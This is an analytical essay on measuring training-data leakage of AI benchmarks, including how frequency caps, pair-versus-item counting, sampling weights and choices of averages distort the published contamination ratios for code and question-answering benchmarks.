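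A common remedy is a *frequency cap*, which ignores any run of words that occurs too often in the corpus. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the documentation for a tool in its NeMo Curator software, describes one. The tool collects runs of up to 13 words from the benchmarks and counts how often each occurs in the training data. By default, it leaves in any run that occurs more than ten times. It deletes rarer runs, along with 200 characters on either side. NVIDIA says the tool follows the approach used for GPT-3.

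The cap removes many false matches, but it treats a widely copied test question like a standard phrase. Every run of words in a question occurs at least as often as the full question, so if the corpus contains 11 exact copies, all of the question's runs exceed the cap and the tool ignores the question.

Suppose 20 items in a 100-item benchmark have leaked, 15 with two copies each and five with 50 copies each. With a cap of ten, the search misses the five items with 50 copies, so the measured leakage ratio is 15% instead of 20%. Those five items account for 250 of the 280 duplicate pairs, so almost all of the copies stay in the training data.

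Removing duplicate files before the search brings many items back under the cap. Checking what the cap has excluded also helps. A standard phrase usually occurs in many benchmark items, but a run from the middle of a test question normally occurs in only one. If such a run occurs 50 times in the corpus, someone should read a few of the documents before dismissing the run.

### How errors in pairs become errors in items

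An item counts as leaked if at least one of its pairs is a duplicate, so one wrong label can be enough to mark it. Suppose the annotators wrongly accept 2% of the non-duplicates. An item with ten candidate pairs, none of them real, then has a

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

chance of being marked as leaked. In Zhou and colleagues' search, about 2% of the items had any candidate pairs, which makes roughly 2,200 items with three pairs each on average. With three pairs, the chance is about 6%.

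Missed pairs have the opposite effect. If a search finds each duplicate pair 60% of the time (its *recall*), it finds an item with a single copy 60% of the time. An item with five copies escapes only if the search misses all five, so the chance of finding it is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

The items a search misses will therefore mostly be those with few copies. Take 100 leaked items, half with one copy and half with five, which makes 300 pairs. The search finds about 60% of the pairs (180) but about 80% of the items (80). It also underestimates the average number of copies per leaked item, giving about 2.3 (180/80) when the real average is 3.

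Both calculations assume the errors are independent, and often they aren't. If ten files are nearly the same, an annotator will probably judge them all alike, and the chance of wrongly marking the item stays close to 2%. If everyone who copied a function pasted it into a long script, a search based on Jaccard similarity is as likely to miss all five copies as to miss one. Extra copies help most when people changed the item in different ways.

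### Labelling only some of the pairs

Zhou and colleagues labelled every candidate pair. A larger corpus or a lower threshold may produce too many pairs to label, in which case researchers could label a random sample of them. Compared with a random sample of items, a random sample of pairs overrepresents items with many copies, because an item with 50 copies has 50 chances of being included.

The five-item example from the beginning shows the effect. Item A has four copies, and B and C have one each. A is one of three leaked items, but it has a 4/6 chance of supplying any pair drawn at random. If somebody draws pairs and averages the number of copies of the items they belong to, the expected result is

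(4 × 4 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 3,

although the true average is 2.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they ask about events that several households can report. If three sisters live apart and a survey asks about illness among siblings, two of them can both report the third's illness. Ayhan describes the standard solution, the *multiplicity estimator*, whose properties Sirken and others worked out in the 1970s. Researchers find out how many households could have reported each event and weight each report accordingly. The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many samples) if people report those numbers correctly.

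For duplicate pairs, the weight is 1/c, where c is the item's number of copies. An item with c copies then contributes c × 1/c = 1 to the total, so the weights of all the pairs add up to the leakage count. If the sample contains n of M candidate pairs, the estimate is

L ≈ (M / n) × the sum of 1/c over the duplicate pairs in the sample.

Non-duplicates in the sample add nothing to the sum. In the example, suppose the six duplicate pairs are the only candidates and the annotators draw three: two belonging to A and one to B. The estimate is

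(6 / 3) × (1/4 + 1/4 + 1) = 3,

which happens to be exactly right. Other samples give 1.5 (three pairs from A) or 4.5 (one from each item). There are 20 possible samples, and their estimates average 3. Counting the different items in each sample and doubling the result would give 4 on average, because A appears in every sample and the doubling counts it twice.

The sample alone doesn't show the right value of c, the number of an item's pairs that are real duplicates. For every item with a confirmed duplicate, the annotators have to go back to the full list of candidates and label all of that item's pairs. Using the number of candidate pairs instead would make the estimate too low. For example, an item with one real copy and nine false alarms would get a weight of 1/10 instead of 1.

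Sampling items is often easier than sampling pairs. The annotators pick flagged items at random and label all the candidate pairs of each one. Every flagged item has the same chance of selection, so the share found to have leaked needs no weighting. If the annotators want only the leakage count, they can start with each item's most similar file and stop at the first duplicate.

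## From duplicate pairs to leaked items

Once the annotators have labelled the candidate pairs, it takes four steps to turn them into a leakage count:

1. Give every benchmark item an identifier that will not change.
2. Drop the pairs that the annotators rejected.
3. Group the remaining pairs by item identifier.
4. Count the groups. The size of each group is that item's number of copies.

In a database, the last three steps are a single query: `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT item_id) FROM pairs WHERE label = 'duplicate'`. For the example from the beginning, with five items and six pairs, the query returns 3.

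A row number is a bad identifier because it can point to a different item after somebody shuffles the file or removes a faulty question. A good identifier combines the benchmark's name and version with the item's own ID. The version matters for *CodeEditorBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, which describes an original version with 7,961 tasks and a second version that leaves out older material, which models are more likely to have seen. Zhou and colleagues searched twelve parts containing about 5,460 tasks, so they cannot have used the whole original version. Row 200 of their file may therefore be a different task from row 200 of somebody else's.

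An item's text is also an unreliable identifier. If a benchmark contains the same question twice, evaluators score it twice, and a leak can distort both scores. Both copies should therefore count as leaked items, but grouping by text would count them as one.

The order of the steps matters too. Grouping the candidates by item and keeping only the most similar file before dropping the rejected pairs can miss leaked items. For example, an item's most similar file may be a different program with a similarity of 0.82, while a real copy with renamed variables scores 0.74. Grouping first discards the copy, and the remaining pair is then rejected, so the item isn't counted.

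It also helps to delete repeated rows before counting. A search that runs in several batches may return the same pair of item and file twice. The repeated rows don't change the number of leaked items, but they make the number of copies per item too high.

### Counting by groups of similar items

Larson and Leach (2026) collapse pairs in another way. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* examines ten benchmarks that turn the bytes of a program into a picture, mostly so that an image classifier can recognise the type of malware. Larson and Leach link any two pictures whose 64-bit fingerprints differ in at most four bits, then use the *union-find* algorithm to group all pictures connected by a chain of links. A test picture counts as leaked if its group also contains a training picture. In the MaleVis benchmark, 50.6% of the test pictures are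 leaked by this definition.

If every link is between a test item and a training file, this rule gives the same count as the four steps above, because an item can only join a group through a link to a file. The counts can differ when test items are also linked to each other. Suppose test item A resembles test item B, and B resembles training file C, but A and C are too different to form a pair. The four steps count only B as leaked, while the grouping rule counts both A and B.

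Counting both is reasonable if every link joins two copies of the same thing. Larson and Leach checked this on the MOTIF collection, for which they had the original programs. The typical distance, where lower numbers mean more similar files, was between 1 and 4 for linked pictures and 390 for pictures from different malware families. Links between programming exercises are much less reliable, so for benchmarks like those Zhou and colleagues studied, it is safer to require a confirmed pair for each item.

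The same groups can also give two different percentages. In AndroDex, another of the ten benchmarks, 35.7% of the original pictures have at least one identical copy, but keeping one picture from each group removes only 26.0% of the originals. The first figure counts every member of a group, and the second counts every member but one. The 9.7% difference is therefore the number of groups as a share of the original pictures, so an average group has 35.7 / 9.7 ≈ 3.7 members. The first kind of figure is the right one for measuring leakage, because the score on every test item in a group may be wrong.

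### Recounting the 83 benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues' 1,950 duplicate pairs involve 1,530 leaked items: 606 in Python benchmarks, 816 in Java and 108 in C and C++. A leaked item has 1,950 / 1,530 ≈ 1.27 copies on average, but this average differs widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Candidate pairs | Duplicate pairs | Leaked items | Copies per leaked item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | 2,175 | 221 | 220 | 1.00 |
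| CodeReview-java | 1,330 | 0 | 0 | – |
| BigCloneBench | 667 | 513 | 508 | 1.01 |
| APPS | 240 | 193 | 108 | 1.79 |
| CodeEditorBench-switch-py | 115 | 103 | 35 | 2.94 |
| QuixBugs | 84 | 84 | 40 | 2.10 |

The count can fall in two steps. First, annotators remove false alarms from the candidate pairs, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in SWE-Bench. Second, duplicate pairs that share a benchmark item are counted as one leaked item. The Python "switch" part of CodeEditorBench, in which a model adapts a program to a new requirement, loses only 12 of its 115 candidates in the manual check, but the remaining 103 pairs contain only 35 leaked items.

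According to the study's tables, 38 of the 83 benchmarks have at least one leaked item. In 24 of these, every leaked item has exactly one copy. Most of the repetition is in seven benchmarks: APPS, QuixBugs and five parts of CodeEditorBench. These seven have 702 pairs for 323 leaked items, or 2.17 copies per item. The other 31 have 1,224 pairs for 1,208 leaked items, or 1.01 copies per item. An average of 1.27 therefore describes both groups poorly.

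All seven consist mainly of programming exercises or classic algorithms. Benchmarks built from one project's bugs or one repository's functions usually have a single matching file per item, but a search of a corpus with more forks could easily give a different result.

### What happens if pairs are divided by items

Dividing the number of duplicate pairs by the number of items is not a reliable way to calculate the leakage ratio, even though both figures are often in the same table. For QuixBugs, the result is 84 / 40 = 210%, which is obviously wrong. The error is more harmful when the result is below 100%, because it then looks like an ordinary leakage ratio.

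| Benchmark | Items | Pairs / items | Leaked items / items |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | 210% | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | 912 | 56.3% | 55.7% |
| CodeEditorBench-switch-java | 433 | 26.1% | 9.9% |
| CodeEditorBench-debug-py | 356 | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| CodeEditorBench-switch-py | 488 | 21.1% | 7.2% |
| SWE-Bench-verified | 500 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The shortcut can also reverse a comparison. CodeEditorBench-switch-py looks twice as contaminated as SWE-Bench-verified when measured by duplicate pairs, but it is less contaminated when measured by leaked items (7.2% against 10.6%).

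Using candidate pairs is even less accurate. CodeReview-java has 1,330 candidate pairs for about 2,210 items, which would give a leakage ratio of 60% instead of 0%.

### Checking the published totals

Anyone who adds up the rows of Zhou and colleagues' tables gets slightly different totals from those in their text.

| Quantity | In the text | Sum of the table rows |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 6,643 and 6,691 | 6,667 |
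| Duplicate pairs | 1,950 | 1,926 |
| Rejected pairs | 4,741 | 4,741 |
| Leaked items, Python | 606 | 606 |
| Leaked items, Java | 816 | 817 |
| Leaked items, C and C++ | 108 | 108 |
| **All leaked items** | 1,530 | 1,531 |

The text and the tables agree on the number of rejected pairs, 4,741 (6,667 − 1,926 in the tables). The larger of the text's two candidate totals and its number of duplicate pairs are both 24 higher than in the tables. Most likely, 24 confirmed duplicates are missing from the tables, perhaps because one row is too low or because a benchmark dropped out late in the study. The smaller candidate total, 6,643, is 24 lower than in the tables. This may be a coincidence, or somebody may have subtracted the 24 pairs instead of adding them.

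The paper also states that the annotators confirmed 28% of the candidates. Both sets of totals give about 29% (1,926 / 6,667 is 28.9%, and 1,950 / 6,691 is 29.1%), so the 28% is probably 28.9% rounded down.

None of this changes the findings much. The number of leaked items stays at 1,531 if the 24 missing pairs all belong to items the tables already count, and rises to 1,555 if each belongs to a different uncounted item. The average number of copies stays between 1.25 and 1.27. The extra Java item matters even less, although knowing which row it came from would be useful. It can't be in BigCloneBench, because 507 leaked items out of 912 would round to 55.6%, and the table gives 55.7%.

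### Why the total is not a number of different items

The benchmarks' leakage counts add up to 1,531, but this total counts some items twice because they appear in two benchmarks. The clearest case is SWE-Bench-verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes as a subset of SWE-Bench. Its 53 leaked items should all be among the 220 in SWE-Bench, so the two benchmarks together have 220 different leaked items, not 273.

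The candidate pairs for these two benchmarks are harder to reconcile. SWE-Bench has 1,954 false alarms, but SWE-Bench-verified, with about a fifth of the items, has six. If the false alarms were evenly spread, SWE-Bench-verified would have almost 400. A few items outside the subset may have matched many files, or Zhou and colleagues may have searched the two benchmarks in different formats. If the formats differed, the annotators could have missed or rejected a pair in one benchmark that they accepted in the other, so the 53 might not all be among the 220.

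LogBench is a less clear-cut case. According to the survey *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025), LogBench-O contains 3,870 functions from GitHub, and its creators made LogBench-T by rewriting them without changing what they do, so that a model was less likely to have seen them. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found 92 leaked items in LogBench-T, compared with 142 in LogBench-O. Rewriting a function may take it below the similarity threshold, but if it doesn't, annotators who accept equivalent code will still mark the function as leaked.

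Most of the 92 are probably rewritten versions of functions among the 142. All 92 count toward LogBench-T's leakage ratio, because evaluators score each of them, but most should not count again in an estimate of how many different functions leaked.

CodeEditorBench has the most complicated overlaps. Guo and colleagues took the material for all its tasks from the same five sources, including LeetCode. In a "switch" task, the model receives a program that solves one problem and must change it to solve a related one. In Guo and colleagues' example, it receives a solution to "Minimum Absolute Difference in BST" and must produce a program for "All Elements in Two Binary Search Trees". They took some of these pairs from LeetCode's own lists of similar questions, and made others by looking for problems that share at least four tags and have very similar descriptions. A problem related to many others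 can therefore be the starting point of several tasks.

Suppose five tasks start from the same solution, and three training files contain it. There are then

5 × 3 = 15 duplicate pairs, 5 leaked items and 1 leaked solution.

Counting each item once reduces the 15 pairs to 5 leaked items, which is the right number for a leakage ratio even if all 5 repeat the same problem. Repetition within the benchmark, rather than in the training data, may also explain some of the 103 pairs in CodeEditorBench-switch-py. The Python, Java and C++ switch parts have 35, 43 and 44 leaked items, and these 122 items could involve far fewer problems if the same ones appear in all three languages.

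Researchers can fix this by giving each item a second identifier for its source, such as the LeetCode problem or the original function. They can then count distinct items for each benchmark's ratio and distinct sources for any total across benchmarks. Without these identifiers, readers can only make rough corrections. For example, removing the 53 items of SWE-Bench-verified leaves 1,478. If all 92 items of LogBench-T also repeat leaked functions in LogBench-O, removing them leaves 1,386, and the overlaps in CodeEditorBench would lower the number further.

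The number of different leaked items also has a lower bound. Zhou and colleagues later pooled the items they had labelled, removed duplicates, and randomly discarded items from the larger class until they had as many leaked items as unleaked ones. The resulting set has 1,300 items, so at least 650 different leaked items must have remained after duplicates were removed. The true number is probably much closer to the upper bound, because most of the leaks come from benchmarks with no obvious overlap. BigCloneBench alone has 508 leaks.

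Two benchmarks can share almost all their questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's 164 questions with more thorough tests. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 161 questions from HumanEval and 162 from HumanEval+. Adding these counts gives 323 leaked questions, but the two benchmarks together contain only about 164 different ones. The paper warns against treating the two as independent.

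### How much of an item has to match

An item can also leak in part, because most items have several parts and a model may have seen only some of them. A multiple-choice item has a question, a set of options and a correct answer. A SWE-Bench item has a description of a problem, the faulty code and the corrected code. Zhou and colleagues' tables don't show which part of a SWE-Bench item matched. If only the description matched, the model saw the problem but not necessarily the solution.

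*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes this distinction with three levels:

- Level 1 requires the complete question.
- Level 2 also requires the options, the passage or the example tests that belong to the question, if there are any.
- Level 3 also requires the reference answer, or for code the complete reference program.

Every item that passes a level has passed the ones before it, so the percentages cannot rise from level 1 to level 3. The paper ignores differences in capital letters and spacing, but it does not count paraphrases, renamed variables or a different program that passes the same tests as matches. All the parts have to occur in one generated question, so if the model writes a question from the test set with different options, and the original options appear under another question, the item stays at level 1.

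The paper looks for leaked items in model outputs, and one output can contain many. In one OpenBookQA run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered its question and then wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched test items completely. If all 500 prompts had produced 14 matches each, the total would have been 7,000 matches but at most 500 leaked items, because each item counts once.

The results for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base show how much the levels can matter.

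| Benchmark | Level 1: question | Level 2: plus options or context | Level 3: plus answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 98.8% | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 89.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 82.0% | 82.0% | 80.1% |
| MBPP+ | 44.7% | 35.4% | 7.4% |
| GPQA-Main | 44.6% | 37.9% | 34.6% |
| MBPP | 25.4% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| MMLU | 11.3% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
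| MMLU-Pro | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| MATH-500 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The choice of level makes little difference for OpenBookQA and GSM8K, because when the model reproduced a question it usually reproduced the answer too. The count falls more for GPQA-Main, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. The model reproduced 200 of the questions, 170 of them with all the options, and 155 with both the options and the right answer.

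The most striking drop is in HumanEval+. The model reproduced 162 of its questions but only 10 of its reference programs, even though it reproduced 158 of the reference programs in HumanEval. The two datasets share the same questions, but their reference programs can differ, and level 3 compares each output with the dataset's own program. The model had evidently learnt HumanEval's solutions, which are just as useful for solving the HumanEval+ problems, so the 6.1% badly understates how much it had learnt about that benchmark.

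The same thing happened with the other three models, although the gap is smaller for the two that leaked least.

| Model | HumanEval, level 1 | HumanEval, level 3 | HumanEval+, level 1 | HumanEval+, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 22.0% | 9.1% | 23.2% | 2.4% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 18.9% | 6.7% | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 78.0% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 98.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 6.1% |

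Level 1 has the opposite weakness, because a model can sometimes produce a question without having seen it. DROP, a reading test, is a likely example. All four models reproduced 7.7% to 12.5% of its questions at level 1, but only 1.9% to 3.3% at level 3. Its questions are often short and formulaic, so a model that has just read a few of them may produce another by chance. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how a description of an everyday event continues, has match rates of 2.0% to 3.4% at level 1 and no matches at level 2.

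Even level 3 fails for WinoGrande, a benchmark made of sentence pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the *easier* cases in one sentence and the *harder* cases in the other. A model that receives one sentence can write the other and its answer without any leak. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande at level 3, including the two that leaked very little elsewhere. The paper advises readers not to treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

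The figures also depend on how much the models could write. The limit was 1,024 tokens for OpenBookQA and MBPP+, but only 256 for MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MBPP, which leaves room for just a few extra questions after each answer. This may explain some of the difference between MBPP and MBPP+. A model can also have trained on an item without writing it out, and the paper notes that a result of zero doesn't prove the training data was clean.

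### Matching the question, the code or both

The three levels all require the question to have leaked, so they leave out items where only the answer has leaked. Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026) include this case in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*. 1C:Enterprise is a Russian platform for business software, and their benchmark tests whether a search model can find the right code for a question in Russian. The question is the *input* and the code is the *label*. Following Dodge and colleagues, they separate items with a match in the input only, the label only, and both.

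The test flags a text if it shares a run of 13 words with the training data. A shorter text has to match in full. The test flags 22.83% of the 530 items in fastcode, the part of the benchmark taken from a catalogue of code snippets.

| What matched in fastcode | Items | Share of 530 |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 75 | 14.15% |
| Question only | 35 | 6.60% |
| Both | 11 | 2.08% |
| **Any match** | **121** | **22.83%** |

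(The numbers of items follow from the published percentages.)

Each item belongs to exactly one category, so the three shares add up to the total. The overlap rates for each field do not. The test flags the code of 86 items and the questions of 46, which makes 132 flags, but 11 items have both. The number of flagged items is therefore

86 + 46 − 11 = 121.

Adding the two rates would give 24.9% instead of 22.8%, because an item with two matching fields would count twice. Counting pairs instead of items is the same mistake on a larger scale.

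Many of these matches are weak evidence of a leak. All 46 matching questions are generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array", which somebody could easily write without having seen the benchmark. Chesnokov and Mingazov attribute much of the code overlap to standard phrases that recur in programs for this platform. The training data contains no exact copy of any code snippet in fastcode, and no question appears in it together with its own code.

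The forum part of the benchmark, with 2,883 longer questions from real discussions, has a much lower rate of 6.28%. In nearly all of these cases (6.24% of the items), only the code matches. The rate for the two parts together is 8.85%, but only 11 items (0.32%) have a match in both fields. Even these need not be leaks of a question with its answer, because Chesnokov and Mingazov do not require the two matches to be in the same training example. The title "Copy an array" may appear in one example and a similar run of code in another.

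## Choosing the denominator and the average

A correct leakage count can still produce a misleading percentage. In Zhou and colleagues' table, APPS has 10,000 items, 108 leaked items and a leakage ratio of 10.8%. But

108 / 10,000 = 1.08%,

and a ratio of 10.8% would need a benchmark of 1,000 items.

The larger size is almost certainly right. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues describe APPS as 10,000 problems, half for training and half for testing. They also report a total of 46,000 items for the 36 Python benchmarks in their table. The sizes add up to about 46,200 if APPS has 10,000 problems, and about 37,200 if it has 1,000. Counting only the test half doesn't explain the ratio, since 108 / 5,000 is about 2.2%. The other 37 benchmarks with leaks have ratios that match their counts and sizes, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. Zhou and colleagues don't comment on the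 difference.

The averages also include the 10.8% figure. With 1.08% instead, the average for Python drops only from 4.8% to 4.5%, but the average for the 33 code generation benchmarks drops from 0.62% to 0.32%. APPS falls from fourth place among the 83 benchmarks to about sixteenth.

At least one later paper relies on the high ratio. *SrDetection* (2026) describes a way to detect leaks from a model's behaviour, without its training data, and applies it to 15 public code models. Several versions of Qwen2.5 showed more leakage on APPS, which the paper calls consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results. If the ratio for APPS is 1.08%, however, APPS is less contaminated than HumanEval (1.8%). The comparison is weak support in either case, because Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's training data, not Qwen's.

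### The average benchmark and the average item

Zhou and colleagues summarise each language by adding up the benchmarks' leakage ratios and dividing by the number of benchmarks. This is a *mean of ratios*, and it gives a benchmark with 40 items the same weight as one with 10,000. A *pooled ratio* divides all the leaked items by all the items, so each item has the same weight. For Python, the pooled ratio is

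606 / 46,000 ≈ 1.3%,

compared with a mean of ratios of 4.8%.

| Language | Benchmarks | Mean of ratios | Pooled ratio | Highest single ratio | Mean without that benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36 | 4.8% | 1.3% | QuixBugs, 100% | 2.0% |
| Java | 27 | 2.8% | 1.9% | BigCloneBench, 55.7% | 0.7% |
| C and C++ | 20 | 0.7% | 0.5% | CodeEditorBench-switch-c, 8.3% | 0.3% |
| **All** | 83 | 3.1% | 1.4% | QuixBugs, 100% | 2.0% |

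(The means use the published 10.8% for APPS, and the pooled ratios use its size of 10,000.)

The order of the two most contaminated languages, Python and Java, depends on the choice of average. Zhou and colleagues report that leakage is lower in Java than in Python. This is true of the mean of the benchmarks' leakage ratios, but when all items are pooled, a Java item is more likely to have leaked than a Python item.

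QuixBugs alone contributes 100 / 36 ≈ 2.8 of Python's 4.8 percentage points, although it contains less than 0.1% of the Python items. It contributes less than 0.1 percentage points to the pooled ratio.

The two averages are closely related. If benchmark i has N_i items and a leakage ratio r_i, it has N_i × r_i leaked items. The pooled ratio is therefore the sum of N_i × r_i divided by the sum of N_i, which is an average of the same ratios weighted by size. The gap between the two averages is

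pooled ratio − mean of ratios = Cov(N, r) / (average size),

where Cov(N, r) is the covariance of size and ratio. To calculate it, we multiply each benchmark's distance from the average size by its distance from the mean ratio, and average the results. The covariance is negative when small benchmarks tend to have high ratios, and then the mean of ratios is the higher of the two. With APPS corrected, the gap for Python is about 3.2 points. QuixBugs, which is far below the average size of about 1,280 items and far above the mean ratio, accounts for 2.6 of them.

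A single small benchmark can also make a whole type of task look contaminated. Zhou and colleagues report an average leakage ratio of 12.5% for nine program repair benchmarks and 0.62% for code generation, and conclude that leakage is a significant problem for program repair.

| Task | Benchmarks | Mean of ratios | Leaked items | All items | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair | 9 | 12.5% | 131 | about 26,900 | 0.49% |
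| Code generation | 33 | 0.62% | 145 | about 30,900 | 0.47% |

Program repair is twenty times as contaminated as code generation by the first average, but the two are practically the same by the second. QuixBugs (100%) and BugsInPy (11.0%) account for almost all of the 12.5% average, and none of the other seven program repair benchmarks has a ratio above 0.41%. The warning is sound for anyone who uses QuixBugs or BugsInPy, but it isn't good evidence about program repair in general.

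A few large benchmarks can dominate the pooled ratio. Two parts of one dataset, API-Misuse-Repair, contain 64% of the program repair items and have leakage ratios of about 0.1%. Including only a tenth of that dataset would have more than doubled the pooled ratio, even with the other benchmarks unchanged.

The mean of ratios depends on how researchers divide their material into benchmarks. CodeEditorBench appears in the tables as twelve benchmarks, four for each language. Merging its four C and C++ parts into one benchmark gives that benchmark a ratio of 61 / 1,877, or 3.2%, and lowers the mean for C and C++ from 0.7% to 0.3%. The pooled ratio stays the same because merging changes neither the number of leaked items nor the total number of items.

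Neither average describes a typical benchmark, so the *median* is better for that purpose. It is the middle ratio when the benchmarks are ranked from lowest to highest. Of the 83 benchmarks, 45 have no confirmed leaks, so the median is zero. For Python alone, it is between 0.02% and 0.03%.

### Matching the average to its use

The mean of ratios is the share of leaked items to expect in a benchmark picked at random from the list. It is more useful than the pooled ratio for judging a leaderboard that averages benchmark scores with equal weights. The pooled ratio is the chance that an item picked at random from all the benchmarks together has leaked, and it is the right figure for estimating how much material a clean-up would remove.

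*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* weights 20 benchmarks equally in its overall score, although their sizes run from 164 items to 26,529. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, counting only complete matches with the answer, the mean of the 20 leakage ratios is about 17.6%. The paper gives enough detail to calculate the pooled ratio too, which is only about 3.2% because the largest benchmarks, such as SuperGPQA and TriviaQA, had hardly any matches.

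When the paper marked the matched items as wrong, the model's overall score fell by 16.6 points. The mean of ratios is close to this drop, and the pooled ratio is far from it. Each benchmark's score falls by the share of its items that the model both reproduced and had answered correctly. The overall drop is the average of these shares, so it can't exceed the mean of ratios. The drop was a little smaller than that mean because the model had already answered some of the reproduced items wrongly.

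A researcher choosing between benchmarks needs each benchmark's own leakage ratio. An average of 4.8% doesn't help them decide between QuixBugs, where every item leaked, and BigCodeBench, where Zhou and colleagues found no leaked items.

### What an item is in BigCloneBench

A benchmark's own ratio still depends on what counts as an item. Svajlenko and Roy, in *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench*, describe BigCloneBench as eight million validated clones, which are pairs of matching pieces of Java code. They used it to measure what share of known clones each of ten detection tools could find. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, describe how researchers later began using it to evaluate machine learning models too. These models typically receive two functions and judge whether they do the same job, so each item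 is a pair.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless list 912 items without saying what they are. The items are probably single functions. A version of the dataset common in machine learning has 9,126 functions, and a tenth of that is 912.6, so Zhou and colleagues may have searched a 10% sample.

The similarity threshold also suggests that the items are single functions. If an item consisted of two equally long functions with nothing in common, a training file with only one of them would have a similarity to the item of at most 0.5. The search required more than 0.7, so it would have found such an item only in a file that contained most of both functions.

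For the same reason, the files that matched probably contained little besides one function, which is unusual for Java source code. This makes it more likely that the cragkhit/elasticsearch repository, which supplied most of the matches, holds re-uploaded benchmark snippets rather than the search engine's own code.

If the items are functions, the leakage ratio of 508 / 912 = 55.7% is the share of functions that leaked. The share of test pairs could be much higher or lower, depending on whether a pair counts as leaked when the model has seen one of its functions or only when it has seen both. Let p be the probability that a function has leaked, and suppose for now that the two functions in a pair leak independently. The probability that neither has leaked is (1 − p)², which gives these ratios:

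| What counts as leaked | Formula | Ratio when p = 55.7% |
|---|---|---|
| A single function | p | 55.7% |
| A pair with at least one leaked function | 1 − (1 − p)² | 80.4% |
| A pair with two leaked functions | p² | 31.0% |

Counting the pairs directly gives the same result. The 912 functions form 415,416 pairs. Both functions have leaked in 128,778 of these (31.0%), and at least one has leaked in 334,010 (80.4%). The average leakage ratio for the Java benchmarks would be 1.8% or 3.7%, depending on the rule, instead of 2.8%.

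A real test set doesn't contain every possible pair, and its functions may not leak independently. People often copy related functions together, so two clones may be more likely than two random functions to have both leaked. If each function appears in equally many test pairs, the two pair ratios always add up to 2p, which is 111.4% here. (A pair with two leaked functions counts under both rules, and a pair with one counts under only one of them.) This limits how far the ratios can move:

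- If leaked functions are always paired with each other, both ratios are 55.7%.
- If leaked functions are paired with unleaked ones as often as possible, every pair has at least one leaked function, and 11.4% have two.

The version with 9,126 functions has about 1.73 million labelled pairs, so the average function is in about 380 of them, but some functions appear in many more pairs than others. One leaked function that appears in many pairs can therefore affect more test pairs than several leaked functions that each appear in only a few. Calculating the exact ratio requires both the list of test pairs and the list of leaked functions.

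Counting only pairs in which both functions leaked is closer to the usual meaning of a leaked question, because the training data then contains everything the model has to compare. But the answer, a label that marks the two functions as clones or not, may not have leaked, because the functions can appear in separate training files without the label. A ratio of 31.0% would therefore still overestimate the share of questions that leaked with their answers.

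### Duplicates inside the benchmark

The denominator also changes when a benchmark repeats its own items. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, looked for repetition in SecretBench, a dataset for training and testing models that detect passwords, keys and other secrets in source code. They compared the 200 characters before and after each possible secret, leaving out the secret itself.

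| Surrounding code | Samples | Kept after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicate found | 21,484 | 21,484 |
| Near-duplicates | 8,472 | 8,472 |
| Exact duplicates | 67,523 | 6,837 |
| **Total** | 97,479 | 36,793 |

Exact duplicates make up 69.3% of the samples, but they contain only 6,837 different pieces of surrounding code, each of which occurs about ten times on average. Suppose a training corpus contained all of these repeated pieces and nothing else from SecretBench. The leakage ratio would be

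67,523 / 97,479 ≈ 69.3% of the samples, but

6,837 / 36,793 ≈ 18.6% of the deduplicated items.

If the corpus contained only the other pieces, the two ratios would be 30.7% and 81.4%. We should expect something closer to the first case, because code with many copies on GitHub is more likely to end up in a corpus. The ratio over samples will therefore usually be higher than the ratio over distinct items.

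Each group of identical samples is like a small benchmark with a leakage ratio of either 0% or 100%. Counting every sample gives a pooled ratio, which weights the groups by size, while counting distinct items gives a mean of ratios, which weights them equally. The ratio should cover the samples that evaluators score, which means all 97,479 unless they remove duplicates first.

The numerator and denominator of a leakage ratio must use the same unit, either distinct items or samples. Dividing 6,837 distinct leaked items by 97,479 samples gives 7.0%, which is neither the share of distinct items that leaked nor the share of samples that leaked.

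The 36,793 items are not all clearly different, because Soltaniani and Ghafari kept every near-duplicate. Each of the 8,472 near-duplicates resembles at least one other, so they form at most 4,236 groups, and keeping one sample from each group would leave at most 32,557 items. However, some of the exact duplicates may be different items, because the comparison excluded the secrets, which can differ between samples with the same surrounding code.

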